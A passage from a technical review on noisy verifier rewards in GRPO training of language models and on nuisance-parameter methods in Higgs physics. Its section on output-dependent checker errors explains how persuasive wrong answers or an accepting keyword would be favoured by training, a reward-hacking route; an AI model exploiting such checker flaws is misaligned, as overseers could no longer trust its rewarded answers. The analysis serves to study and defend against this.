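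The forward correction does change individual updates. When the checker rejects every answer in a group, GRPO gives each answer a weight of zero, while the forward correction gives each a weight of −0.8. This isn't obviously an improvement. On a question that the model answers correctly 2% of the time, the average squared weight is about 0.57 with the forward correction, compared with 0.10 after subtracting the average. The expected update is the same in both cases, so the extra size is noise.

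*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) uses a different remedy. It applies the backward correction, then divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. It calculates this estimate from the variance of the corrected rewards, after subtracting the part that the checker's errors add.

Changing the learning rate would not have the same effect, because errors inflate the standard deviation by different amounts on different questions. With the same two error rates, GRPO keeps 70% of the normal update on a question the model gets right half the time, but only 31% on one it gets right 2% of the time. The adjustment restores the weight of hard questions and very easy ones. With small groups, the variance estimate is rough and can be negative, in which case the algorithm substitutes a small positive number.

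### Results with injected errors

Cai and colleagues trained several models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, flipping a correct checker's verdicts at rates of ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2. Across six mathematics tests, models trained on the uncorrected rewards scored well below those trained on correct rewards, and both corrections recovered most of the difference.

Training with uncorrected noisy rewards reduced Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's general ability, and both corrections prevented this loss. Before training, the model averaged 54.5% on four tests unrelated to the training task, covering general knowledge, science and common sense. Its average was 55.0% after training with correct rewards, but 36.8% after training with uncorrected noisy rewards. The backward and forward corrections gave averages of 54.8% and 55.2%, respectively.

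A 30% weaker signal should not lower a model's score on unrelated tests by a third. GRPO's normalisation may be responsible for the drop. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong. A perfect checker gives them equal rewards, so there is no update. A checker with a 10% false-positive rate accepts at least one of them 57% of the time. If it accepts only one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, so a single mistake produces a large update. The corrected runs leave out this normalisation, so some of their benefit may come from that rather than from using the error rates.

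El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiments, which compare corrected and uncorrected runs of a GRPO variant that never divides by the standard deviation. The only difference between the two is the factor 1/J. They trained two small models on school-level word problems, with these results (percentage correct):

| ρ0, ρ1 | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
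|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

With correct rewards, the models reached 74.3% and 65.7%. The correction helped in all ten comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It still helped, by 4 to 8 points, in a short test with the usual limit on update size switched on.

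But by the same algebra, the corrected run at J = 0.7 optimises the same objective as an uncorrected run with a KL weight of 0.007 instead of 0.01. That uncorrected run is the obvious control, but the published comparisons don't include it. The Llama model also did up to 5 points better with corrected noisy rewards than with perfect ones. The correction can't supply more information than a perfect checker, so the original settings probably didn't suit this model. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation.

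A correction that makes the reward right on average also doesn't remove its randomness. On a harder mathematics set, Qwen3-4B scored 52.2% when trained with correct rewards, 24.9% with error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, and 31.6% after correction, which recovered about a quarter of the loss.

### Results with real checkers

With a rule-based checker, ρ1 is the rate that matters. Cai and colleagues estimated it during training, by sending a random 10% of rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that can overturn the rejection. The calculation goes like this:

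1. Suppose the checker accepts 424 answers in a batch and rejects 600.
2. About 60 of the rejected answers go to appeal, and TinyV overturns 15.
3. Scaling up by ten gives an estimated 150 wrongly rejected answers.
4. The estimate of ρ1 is 150/(150 + 424), or 26%.
5. A running average, with a weight of 0.9 on the old value and 0.1 on the new one, smooths the estimate.

The table gives the average percentage of single attempts that were correct over the six mathematics tests.

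| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.3 | 25.7 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Language model as judge | 27.0 | 32.1 | 29.6 |
| Rule-based checker with appeals | 30.1 | 40.1 | 39.3 |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

Adding the forward correction to appeals raises scores by 2.4 to 3.8 points. For the smallest model, most of the gain over the plain checker comes from two 30-problem competition papers, and the model's scores on two of the larger tests fell slightly. The advantage shrinks when a model gets eight attempts at each problem. The plain checker then does about as well as the correction on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (42.6% against 42.4%) and better on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (27.7% against 26.8%).

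El Mansouri and colleagues used reward models as checkers and counted a positive score as a pass. One, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. With the variant that skips the standard deviation, the correction raised accuracy on word problems by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

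Their runs with standard GRPO show how much scores can vary by chance. By their own algebra, the backward correction with ordinary normalisation is identical to no correction. Yet it scored 72.8% with one reward model, against 76.5% without correction, and 73.1% with the other, against 72.4%. They take the drop as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary, but if the two methods are the same, the 3.7-point difference must be chance. The full correction's gains in these runs, 2.7 and 2.8 points, are smaller than that difference.

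### Getting the rates right

An audit has to count errors separately among correct and wrong answers. The earlier estimate of J = 0.50 for a language-model judge is wrong because it uses 33.6% as ρ0 and 16.2% as ρ1. Cai and colleagues calculated both figures as shares of all 500 answers they checked, but ρ0 is a share of the wrong answers only, and ρ1 is a share of the correct ones. J can't be above about 0.04, no matter how the 500 answers divide between correct and wrong. The judge's verdicts were therefore close to worthless, which fits its poor results as a reward.

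The audit must also be large if the checker is bad. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that estimating J to within a fraction δ, with probability 1 − η, takes at most

m = 2·log(4/η) / (δ²·J²)

correct answers and as many wrong ones. For 10% accuracy with 95% confidence, that is about 1,800 of each at J = 0.7 and 88,000 at J = 0.1. They used 747 of each, and made the wrong answers by altering correct ones, so their false-positive rates may not hold for mistakes that a model makes by itself.

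Moderate errors in the estimated rates do little harm, because they mostly change the scale. Cai and colleagues kept the true rates at 0.1 and 0.2 and gave the algorithm values up to 0.1 too high or too low. This barely affected the forward correction. The backward correction did worse when the estimates were too high, because that makes the denominator too small and the corrected rewards too large. For example, assuming rates of 0.2 and 0.3 makes the corrected rewards 1.4 times the right size.

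Rates that change during training are a bigger problem. An example is the verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% with a stronger model. If it also rejects 10% of correct answers throughout, J falls from 0.58 to 0.07. A backward correction that still uses the error rates from the first audit gives correct answers an average reward of 1.0 and wrong ones 0.88. Continuous estimation, as in the appeals procedure, can track such a change only if the second checker is reliable. That procedure also assumes that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer, so it can't detect a rise in false positives.

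Error rates can also differ between problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest. Correcting every problem with a single pair of rates then gives hard problems too little weight, though the expected update for each problem still points in the right direction as long as its J is positive.

### When the error depends on the output

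Both corrections assume that, once we know whether an answer is correct, the checker's mistake is unrelated to how the answer is written. Without that assumption, the expected update has an extra term. If w is the weight from the forward correction, then among answers with the same true reward r*

E[w·G | r*] = E[w | r*]·E[G | r*] + Cov(w, G | r*)

where E is an average and Cov a covariance. The correction sets the first term to its proper value but doesn't touch the second, the *covariance residual*. This term is nonzero when the features that sway the checker are also features the policy can make more or less common.

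Suppose half of the wrong answers are written persuasively, and the checker accepts 20% of those and none of the others. The average false-positive rate is still 0.1. After the backward correction, persuasive wrong answers receive an average reward of +0.14 and plain ones −0.14. The average across all wrong answers is zero, but training favours persuasive mistakes over plain ones. As persuasive mistakes become more common, the average false-positive rate rises towards 0.2.

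A keyword that always gets wrong answers accepted is worse. Every wrong answer containing it earns 1.29, while correct answers average 1 because the checker rejects a fifth of them. The correction can't fix this because it uses only the verdict, so every accepted answer gets the same reward. Cai and colleagues recommend testing whether superficial features predict the checker's verdicts and, if so, strengthening the checker or modelling its reliability separately for different kinds of answer.

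Using separate error rates for each style would solve the persuasion example. For persuasive answers, with ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.2, the reward is 1.33 for an accepted answer and −0.33 for a rejected one. For plain answers, with ρ0 = 0 and ρ1 = 0.2, the rewards are 1.25 and 0. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0 in either style, so being persuasive no longer raises the average reward. But this requires knowing which feature matters and measuring the rates for each style. It also can't fix the keyword case, because if the checker accepts every answer containing the word, J is zero for those answers and the formula divides by zero.

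## How is an error of unknown size treated as a nuisance parameter?

An audited error rate can go into a correction as a fixed number, but particle physicists often know an error less precisely. With the tau energy scale, they know the form of the error but only roughly its size, so they keep the scale in their model as an unknown, ν, and look for an estimate that allows for every plausible value.

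They start from the *likelihood* L(μ, ν), which is the probability of the observed data if the quantity of interest is μ and the nuisance parameter is ν. In the Higgs example, μ is the *signal strength*, the number of Higgs events divided by the number that theory predicts. An extra unknown makes the estimate of μ less precise, because a change in ν can look like a change in μ. Physicists limit this loss with a *control measurement* u, such as a separate calibration of the detector. Cowan (2018), in *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters*, gives the most common form, which up to a constant is

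L(μ, ν) = p(data | μ, ν) · exp(−(u − ν)² / 2σ_u²)

where σ_u is the uncertainty of the control measurement. The second factor penalises values of ν far from u.

### Profiling and marginalising

There are two standard ways to get from L(μ, ν) to a function of μ alone:

- profiling: L_prof(μ) = max over ν of L(μ, ν)
- marginalising: L_marg(μ) = ∫ L(μ, ν) π(ν) dν

Profiling uses the best-fitting ν for each candidate value of μ. Marginalising averages over ν, weighted by the *prior* π(ν), which describes what the analyst believed about ν before seeing any of the data in L.

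To get an interval from the profile likelihood, physicists calculate

t(μ) = −2 ln [L_prof(μ) / L_prof(μ̂)]

where μ̂ is the best-fitting value, and keep every μ for which t is at most 1. With enough data, this interval has a *coverage* of 68.3%, meaning that it contains the true value in 68.3% of repeated experiments.

The two methods agree when all the errors are Gaussian and ν is a simple offset. Suppose a scale reads y = 10.0 grams with a random error of σ_y = 0.3, and a calibration estimates its offset as u = 0 with an uncertainty of σ_u = 0.4. The reading has mean μ + ν.

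1. For a fixed μ, the best-fitting ν is an average of y − μ and u, weighted by how precise each one is.
2. Substituting this value gives −2 ln L_prof(μ) = (y − u − μ)² / (σ_y² + σ_u²), plus a constant.
3. Integrating over ν with a flat prior gives the same function of μ, because the sum of two independent Gaussian errors is Gaussian and its variance is the sum of theirs.

Either way, the answer is 10.0 ± 0.5 grams. Weighing the object 100 times would cut the random error to 0.03 grams, but the total uncertainty would only fall to 0.4 grams. Reducing it further would require a better calibration.

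### Where the two methods disagree

Profiling can fail badly when the number of nuisance parameters grows with the data. The standard example is the Neyman–Scott problem. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of 1,000 stones twice to estimate the variance σ² of the scale's random error. The stones' true weights are 1,000 nuisance parameters, because the laboratory only wants to know σ².

Let d be the difference between the two readings of a stone. The best-fitting weight is the average of the two readings, so each reading misses it by d/2, and the profiled estimate of σ² is the average of d²/4 over all the stones. But d is the difference of two independent readings, so d² averages 2σ², and the estimate averages σ²/2, half the correct value. Weighing more stones doesn't correct this, because each stone adds an unknown weight along with its two readings.

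Marginalising over each stone's weight with a flat prior gives a likelihood for that stone proportional to (1/σ)·exp(−d²/4σ²). The product of these likelihoods over all the stones is highest when σ² equals the average of d²/2, and this estimate of σ² is correct on average.

The tau energy scale doesn't cause this problem because all the collisions in a dataset share one value. The problem would arise if we modeled a grader as having a separate unknown strictness for each question and had only two graded answers per question.

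A different weakness of marginalising is that a prior can look neutral and still determine the answer. Suppose ten kinds of background each contribute between 0 and 100 events, and an experiment counts 800 events in total. Flat priors on the ten backgrounds seem to express ignorance, but they give the total background a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 91. The marginalised estimate of the signal is therefore about 300, with an uncertainty of under 100. Profiling shows that the count alone does not support this estimate, because any signal from 0 to 800 fits equally well with some combination of backgrounds.

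A flat prior also depends on how the analyst writes the parameter. If a factor lies between 0.5 and 2, a prior flat in the factor gives a probability of two thirds that it exceeds 1, while a prior flat in its logarithm gives one half. This choice matters little when there is a precise control measurement.

### Three ways to train a classifier

Before any of this, physicists have to decide what to do about ν when they train their classifier. *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics*, by Aishik Ghosh, Benjamin Nachman and Daniel Whiteson, compares three options that use ν differently. With S for signal, B for background and ideal training on equal numbers of each, the classifiers learn these functions:

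- Trained at the nominal value ν₀: c(x) = p(x | S, ν₀) / [p(x | S, ν₀) + p(x | B, ν₀)]
- Trained on data with many values of ν mixed together: c(x) = ⟨p(x | S, ν)⟩ / [⟨p(x | S, ν)⟩ + ⟨p(x | B, ν)⟩], where ⟨ ⟩ is an average over ν
- Trained with ν as an extra input: c(x, ν) = p(x | S, ν) / [p(x | S, ν) + p(x | B, ν)]

The second option is *data augmentation*, and the third gives a *parameterised classifier*. In each case the measurement then goes as follows:

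1. Simulate signal and background at several values of ν, and sort the events into bins by their score. This gives the expected counts s_j(ν) and b_j(ν) in bin j.
2. Score the real events and count them in each bin.
3. Calculate the likelihood of those counts when the expected number in bin j is μ·s_j(ν) + b_j(ν), and multiply by the constraint on ν.
4. Profile over ν.

With a parameterised classifier, the analyst can score the real events without knowing the true ν. The analyst rescores them at each value of ν that the fit tries, so the counts in step 2 change during the fit.

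A classifier trained at the wrong ν separates signal from background less well, which widens the interval but does not by itself bias the measurement. The bias in the earlier toy model came from predicting the background at one fixed slope, whereas here the predicted counts vary with ν.

Data augmentation treats each collision as if it had its own randomly drawn energy scale ν, but all the collisions in a real dataset share one. It is therefore not equivalent to marginalising over ν for the whole dataset. The marginal likelihood of a dataset is the average over ν of the product of its collisions' likelihoods. An augmented classifier instead approximates a product of separate averages, one for each collision, which loses the information that ν is the same for all of them.

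### Two comparisons

Ghosh and colleagues first tried the methods on an artificial problem with two measurements per event. Signal events cluster around the point (cos ν, sin ν) and background events around the opposite point, with a spread of 0.7 in each direction. Changing ν rotates the line between the two clusters. The nominal classifier assumes that ν is 45 degrees.

They measured separation by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random signal event scores higher than a random background event. At a true angle of 45 degrees, the nominal classifier's AUC was 0.978. At 90 degrees it fell to 0.924, while the parameterised classifier, given the correct angle, stayed at 0.978. The nominal classifier did worse because it separates events along a line 45 degrees away from the one joining the cluster centres. The centres are 2 units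 apart, but only 1.41 units apart when measured along that line.

In a real measurement the angle is unknown, so the profile likelihood of μ is a fairer test. At 45 degrees, the nominal and parameterised classifiers both gave the best possible precision. At 90 degrees, every method except the parameterised classifier became much less precise. The fit with the nominal classifier couldn't distinguish 90 degrees from 0, since both are 45 degrees from the direction it assumes. Augmentation didn't solve the problem, because the average of angles spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees is also 45. A fourth classifier, trained adversarially to ignore ν, also did poorly at one angle or the other.

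The second comparison used simulated Higgs decays to tau particles from an earlier public competition, with the tau energy scale as ν. Here, changing ν affects the number of selected events as well as their measurements. About 719,000 events passed the selection at ν = 1, with 14% fewer at 0.9 and 14% more at 1.1. Ghosh and colleagues trained the augmented and parameterised classifiers at 24 values of ν between 0.7 and 1.4, and tested all the methods at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1. They also trained separate classifiers at exactly 0.8 and 1.1 to show the best achievable result. The parameterised classifier matched the best result at all three test values. The nominal classifier did so only at 1.0, where augmentation and adversarial training did slightly worse.

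These shifts of 10% and 20% are far larger than the 1% uncertainty in the Higgs benchmark described earlier. At 1%, the nominal classifier would be nearly right, so a parameterised one would probably have only a small advantage. The comparison also varied only one nuisance parameter.

### The FAIR Universe challenge

The FAIR Universe Higgs uncertainty challenge was a more demanding test. It was an official competition of the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference and the source of the 280-million-event dataset. The organisers chose signal strengths μ between 0.1 and 3, distorted the data with hidden values of six nuisance parameters, and asked entrants for a 68.27% interval for μ. Entrants had a program that applied the same six types of distortion to their own simulated events.

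| Nuisance parameter | What it changes | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Tau energy scale | Momentum of taus that decay into hadrons | 1 ± 0.01 |
| Jet energy scale | Momentum of jets (sprays of particles) | 1 ± 0.01 |
| Soft missing momentum | Extra noise in the missing momentum | Log-normal, between 0 and 5 |
| Total background | Number of background events of every kind | 1 ± 0.001 |
| Top-quark pairs | Number of events of this kind | 1 ± 0.02 |
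| Pairs of W or Z bosons | Number of events of this kind | 1 ± 0.25 |

*Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (He, Krause and Wang, 2025) lists expected counts of 966 Higgs events and about 946,000 background events. The 0.1% uncertainty in the total background is therefore about as large as the whole signal, and so is the ordinary random fluctuation in the count. Counting events would determine μ only to about ±1.4, even without the other five nuisance parameters, so entrants had to use the shapes of the distributions.

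The data can also narrow down the nuisance parameters. He and colleagues select a region with about 1,000 expected events, of which 597 are pairs of W or Z bosons. The total count fluctuates randomly by about 32 events, so it determines the size of this background to within roughly 5%, compared with 25% beforehand. The tau energy scale is easy to constrain because changing it moves events across the 26 GeV threshold. The total background is hard to narrow further because its allowed variation is already small.

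The score rewarded narrow intervals with the right coverage:

score = −ln [(w + 0.01) · f(c)]

Here w is the average width of the intervals and c is their coverage. The penalty f(c) is 1 if coverage is within two standard errors of 68.27% and rises steeply outside that range. It rises faster when coverage is too low because physicists consider overconfidence worse than excessive caution, as Benato and colleagues explain.

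Two entries tied for first place. A team from the Institute of High Energy Physics (HEPHY) in Vienna built a model of the full likelihood. A classifier trained at the nominal values estimated how likely each event was to come from each of four processes, and the team then calibrated its output. Other networks learned how the three measurement distortions change the density of events:

p(x | ν) / p(x | 0) ≈ exp(Σ ν_A · Δ_A(x))

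The sum has nine terms: three linear ones, three squares and three products of two different nuisance parameters. The networks learn the functions Δ_A(x). The three background sizes don't need networks, because they only multiply the number of events. The team could then evaluate the likelihood at any ν, and profile it, without new simulations. They estimated that using individual events instead of bins made the interval 20% narrower.

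Ibrahim Elsharkawy of the University of Illinois trained two *normalising flows*, which are networks that learn a probability density. One learned to assign higher density to signal events and lower density to background, and the other learned the reverse. A classifier took the flows' outputs as extra inputs and trained on 1,000 mixtures of events with randomly chosen nuisance parameters. Elsharkawy then fitted μ and the two energy scales to the classifier's binned scores. To turn the estimate of μ into an interval, he used a Neyman construction, in which he simulated how far estimates spread at each true μ and kept the true values compatible with his estimate.

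Yota Hashizume of Kyoto University came third with decision trees that predicted an interval directly from summary statistics of a whole dataset. Training took one processor-core hour, compared with 200 for the Vienna entry.

The table's scores come from Benato and colleagues. The final coverages and widths come from He and colleagues, who report them only for the two winners.

| Entry | Coverage | Average width | Public score | Final score |
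|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEPHY | 66.8% | 0.460 | 0.878 | −0.582 |
| Elsharkawy | 67.0% | 0.497 | 0.823 | −0.576 |
| Hashizume | – | – | 0.179 | −2.16 |

The scoring rule probably explains the large fall between the public and final scores. A width of 0.46 with no penalty would score about 0.76. The public leaderboard used 1,000 simulated datasets, and at that number the rule does not penalize coverage as low as 65.3%. The final round used more datasets, and the limit rises with the number, reaching 67.3% at 10,000. Both winners were therefore slightly overconfident, by an amount that only a large test could detect.

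*Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining the two winning methods. The methods' results were not strongly correlated, so neither method had extracted all the available information.

He and colleagues later tested data augmentation on the same benchmark. They trained one classifier with 100 random settings of the nuisance parameters ν per pass through the data, then profiled over ν. They did not use a parameterised classifier because the fit would have to run it again at every trial value of ν. Coverage was 67.0%, like the winners', but the average interval width was 0.634.

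They attribute the wider intervals mainly to averaging over ν in training, though binning may also lose information and their test protocol differed. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Elsharkawy's classifier was also trained on mixed values of ν and also used bins. In their own control experiment, the scores were almost as stable when they trained the same network at the nominal values only. For shifts of this size, augmentation made little difference, and profiling dealt with most of the problem.

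### A real measurement at the Large Hadron Collider

In a real experiment, no one knows the right answer in advance, and there are many more nuisance parameters. The ATLAS Collaboration, which runs one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, has used neural networks to build the likelihood for a measurement of *off-shell* Higgs bosons, whose mass is far above the usual 125 GeV. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) describes the method, and its companion paper, *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H∗→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2024), applies it to collisions that produce four electrons or muons.

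In this process, signal and background interfere as waves do, so the expected distribution has one term proportional to μ and another proportional to √μ. As a result, no single score is ideal for every value of μ. The team instead used classifiers to learn ratios of probability densities, then used those ratios to estimate the likelihood of each event from 14 measured quantities.

The collaboration considered making the classifiers depend on all the nuisance parameters and rejected the idea as impractical. An analysis of this kind can have more than 100 sources of systematic uncertainty. Physicists usually simulate each one at only three values: the nominal one, and one standard deviation above and below. They vary one parameter at a time, so no simulated events show what happens when two change together. ATLAS therefore assumed that the effects multiply:

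p(x | ν) = p(x | nominal) · g₁(x, ν₁) · g₂(x, ν₂) · …

For each nuisance parameter and each physical process, classifiers learn to distinguish shifted from nominal simulation, which gives the factor g at two shifted values of the parameter. A smooth curve interpolates between them. The model multiplies the factors for different parameters, so if one shift makes an event 10% more likely and another makes it 5% more likely, both together make it 15.5% more likely. The Vienna team could simulate joint shifts, so its entry in the challenge could learn departures from this rule.

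The new method raised the expected significance of the off-shell signal from 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations, using the same collisions as the previous analysis. The observed significance was 2.5 standard deviations, but the expected value is a better measure of the method because the observed value also depends on chance. The measured signal strength was 0.87, with an uncertainty of +0.75 and −0.54. This agrees with the predicted value of 1, but the uncertainty is so large that the agreement is only a weak test of how well ATLAS handled the nuisance parameters.

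When networks supply the likelihood itself, a wrong density ratio can shift the result, whereas a poor classifier in a binned analysis only makes the result less precise. ATLAS checked the ratios by using them to reweight one simulated sample to match another. A second classifier, trained to tell the two samples apart, could not do so.

ATLAS trained many networks on resampled versions of the same simulated events and averaged them. To estimate the uncertainty due to limited simulation, the team resampled the trained networks and measured how much the average changed. Shyamsundar (2025), in *Comment on "An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS"*, points out that this procedure misses the error from having too few events, because all the networks share the same original ones. In a toy example with a million data points, the true error was 0.1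 and the procedure gave 0.0032. Training more networks would push the estimate towards zero without adding any simulated events.

Shyamsundar expects little effect on the published measurement, because ATLAS reported that limited simulation contributed only a small part of the total uncertainty. This is only partly reassuring, since ATLAS obtained that small figure using the procedure in question.

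### What the method requires

The true value of ν must lie within the range the model covers. For example, He and colleagues tabulated the two energy scales from 0.96 to 1.04, four standard deviations in each direction. Predictions outside such a range aren't guaranteed to be sensible, and widening the range doesn't help if the error has a different form, such as a miscalibration that grows with momentum.

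The analyst must also be able to rerun or reweight the simulator at each value of ν. This takes little computation for the tau energy scale, because a program can multiply the momenta of existing events and recalculate everything that depends on them. The selection must come after the shift, so the challenge's raw data included taus down to about 23 GeV to let events move above the 26 GeV threshold. The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of parameters. For three parameters, He and colleagues needed a grid of 11,849 points, and a similar grid for 100 would be impossible. Some errors have no continuous parameter to vary. For example, physicists may have only two separate programs that simulate how quarks turn into jets.

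With rewards, a control measurement can also go out of date, just as an audit can, because the policy's outputs change during training.

Finally, the constraint on ν has to reflect the actual uncertainty in ν. In the scale example, suppose the analyst assumes a calibration uncertainty of 0.4 grams when it is really 0.8. The analyst still reports an interval of ±0.5 grams, but its coverage is 44% instead of 68%.

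A powerful fit makes this condition harder to meet, because it can use the data to constrain ν much more tightly than the control measurement does. The Vienna team gained precision this way in the challenge. This was legitimate because the organisers had generated the distortions with exact formulas. The ATLAS method paper treats the same behaviour in a real experiment as a warning sign that the fit may be relying on details of an oversimplified error model. It recommends checking how far each nuisance parameter has moved and splitting suspicious ones into independent parts.

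### Errors on errors

Cowan's paper addresses the case where σ_u, the size of the systematic uncertainty, is itself uncertain. This is common for theoretical predictions. A physicist may vary an arbitrary scale in the calculation by a factor of two and take the change in the result as the uncertainty. Cowan thinks reasonable choices can differ by 50% or even a factor of two. The off-shell measurement has uncertainties of this kind. The team varied two such scales by factors of one half and two, then increased the resulting uncertainty by 50% for one range of masses and doubled it for events with an energetic jet.

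Cowan treats the true variance σ_u² as another nuisance parameter and the assigned variance v as an imperfect estimate of it, following a gamma distribution. The analyst supplies a number r, the relative "error on the error". If r is 0.5, the assigned uncertainty could easily be wrong by half. Profiling over σ_u² then replaces the usual penalty (u − ν)²/σ_u² in −2 ln L with

(1 + 1/(2r²)) · ln [1 + 2r²(u − ν)²/v]

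The new penalty grows much more slowly for large deviations, as the values from this formula show:

| Distance of ν from u, in assigned standard deviations | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 14.8 | 7.8 |

A discrepancy of five standard deviations is almost impossible when r = 0, but when r = 0.5 it is less surprising than one of three standard deviations would be under the usual penalty. The formula is equivalent to replacing the Gaussian constraint with a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. *Implementing Errors on Errors* (2025) compares this with a Bayesian version, in which marginalising over a gamma prior also produces a Student's t distribution.

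Cowan's model differs most from the usual Gaussian method when measurements disagree. Suppose two experiments measure the same quantity, each with a total uncertainty of 1.4. Under the Gaussian method, their average has an uncertainty of 1.0 whether the results are 10 and 10 or 5 and 15. In Cowan's model, the interval around the average widens as the disagreement grows, and an outlier has less influence on the average.

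Profiling over a poorly known variance reintroduces a version of the Neyman–Scott problem. For a single measurement with an uncertain variance, the best-fitting variance is v/(1 + 2r²). If the assigned uncertainty comes from only two estimates, r is 0.71 and the best-fitting variance is half of v. Intervals based on the usual large-sample rule are therefore too narrow. Under Cowan's formulas, a nominal 68.3% interval covers the true value only 53% of the time at r = 0.5. The Bartlett correction, which divides the test statistic t by its expected value, restores coverage to 68.2%.

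The analyst still has to choose r, usually by asking the people who assigned the original uncertainties how far off they might be.

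## Can a model be trained to be less sensitive to the error?

Profiling deals with a nuisance parameter ν after training. Physicists have also tried to train networks whose output is less affected by changes in ν. *Decorrelation* does this by removing information about ν from the output. *Sensitivity-aware training* is the broader approach of using a loss, or a set of inputs, that accounts for how the result changes with ν. Its most direct form uses the expected uncertainty of the final measurement as the loss.

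### Two networks in competition

In statistics, a *pivot* is a quantity whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown parameters. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, set out to make a classifier's score c into a pivot, which means that

p(c = s | ν) = p(c = s | ν′)

for every score s and every pair of values ν and ν′. A physicist who keeps all events scoring above 0.9 would then keep the same fraction of them whatever ν is.

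The method adds a second network, the *adversary*, which receives only the classifier's score and predicts ν from it. If its predictions are better than the prior for ν, the score still carries information about ν. The classifier's loss is

L = L_class − λ · L_adv

where L_class is the usual classification loss (the average of −log of the probability given to the correct label) and L_adv is the average of −log r(ν | c), with r the probability density that the adversary gives to the true ν. Training goes like this:

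1. Simulate events at many values of ν drawn from its prior, and record the label and the ν of each event.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and update the adversary for several steps, to lower L_adv.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and update the classifier once, to lower L. Because of the minus sign, this step makes labels easier to predict and ν harder.
4. Repeat.

The adversary can always output the prior, so L_adv has an upper limit once the adversary is fully trained. In a toy example with a standard normal prior, the limit is 1.42, and L_adv rose towards it during training.

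Louppe and colleagues prove that if some classifier is both as accurate as possible and a pivot, the ideal solution of this game is such a classifier. They don't prove that the alternating updates reach it. Often no such classifier exists, because ν moves the boundary between the classes. The weight λ then sets the trade-off. A value near 0 gives an ordinary classifier, and a large value makes the classifier less dependent on ν but also less accurate.

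A less accurate classifier can still give a better measurement. In their physics example, the classifier had to distinguish jets produced by fast W bosons from ordinary jets. The nuisance was *pileup*, extra proton collisions that overlap with the one of interest, and it was set to one of two extremes, either none or an average of 50. The researchers scored each classifier by the approximate significance it would give to 100 signal events among 1,000 background events, including the systematic uncertainty. Without the adversary, the best significance was about 7, whether the training data had no pileup or a mixture of the two levels. With the adversary, it rose to 7.8 at λ = 10 but fell when λ was as high as 500.

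### When invariance costs everything

The earlier example of rotating clusters, with signal and background on opposite sides of a circle, shows how bad the compromise can get. Suppose ν could be any angle, and suppose we require the scores of each class to have the same distribution at every angle. Signal at angle ν sits exactly where background sits at angle ν + 180°, so

p(c | signal, ν) = p(c | background, ν + 180°) = p(c | background, ν)

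The first equality follows from the geometry and the second from the invariance requirement. Signal and background therefore have identical score distributions, so the classifier can't separate them. A parameterised classifier still can, so the data contain the information needed to separate them, and requiring invariance discards it.

This is why *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (Ghosh and Nachman, 2021) recommends decorrelation only where classification doesn't depend strongly on ν, and suggests profiling otherwise. Its other, much more serious condition concerns what the analyst knows about the error.

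### Distance correlation

Adversarial training can be hard to tune. Ghosh and Nachman gave their adversary five hidden layers against the classifier's two, because its task was harder, and multiplied its gradient by ten to stabilise training. Some other settings gave better invariance, but their results varied a lot from run to run.

A fixed penalty avoids the second network. The best-known choice is the *distance correlation* between the score and the nuisance parameter, which Kasieczka and Shih proposed for this purpose in 2020. For a batch of events, the calculation is:

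1. For every pair of events, write down the difference in score, |c_i − c_j|, in one table and the difference in nuisance parameter, |ν_i − ν_j|, in another.
2. In each table, subtract the row average and the column average from every entry, and add back the overall average.
3. Multiply matching entries of the two tables, average the products, scale the result by the same quantity for each table with itself, and take the square root.

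The distance correlation lies between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, it is 0 only if the score and ν are independent, whereas ordinary correlation can be 0 even when they are dependent. For example, if ν is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the score is 1, 0 or 1 respectively, the ordinary correlation is 0 and the distance correlation is 0.56.

The penalty is simpler to train with than an adversary, but it still conflicts with accuracy, so the analyst has to choose λ. An independent score is just as useless in the rotating-cluster case.

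### Using the uncertainty as the loss

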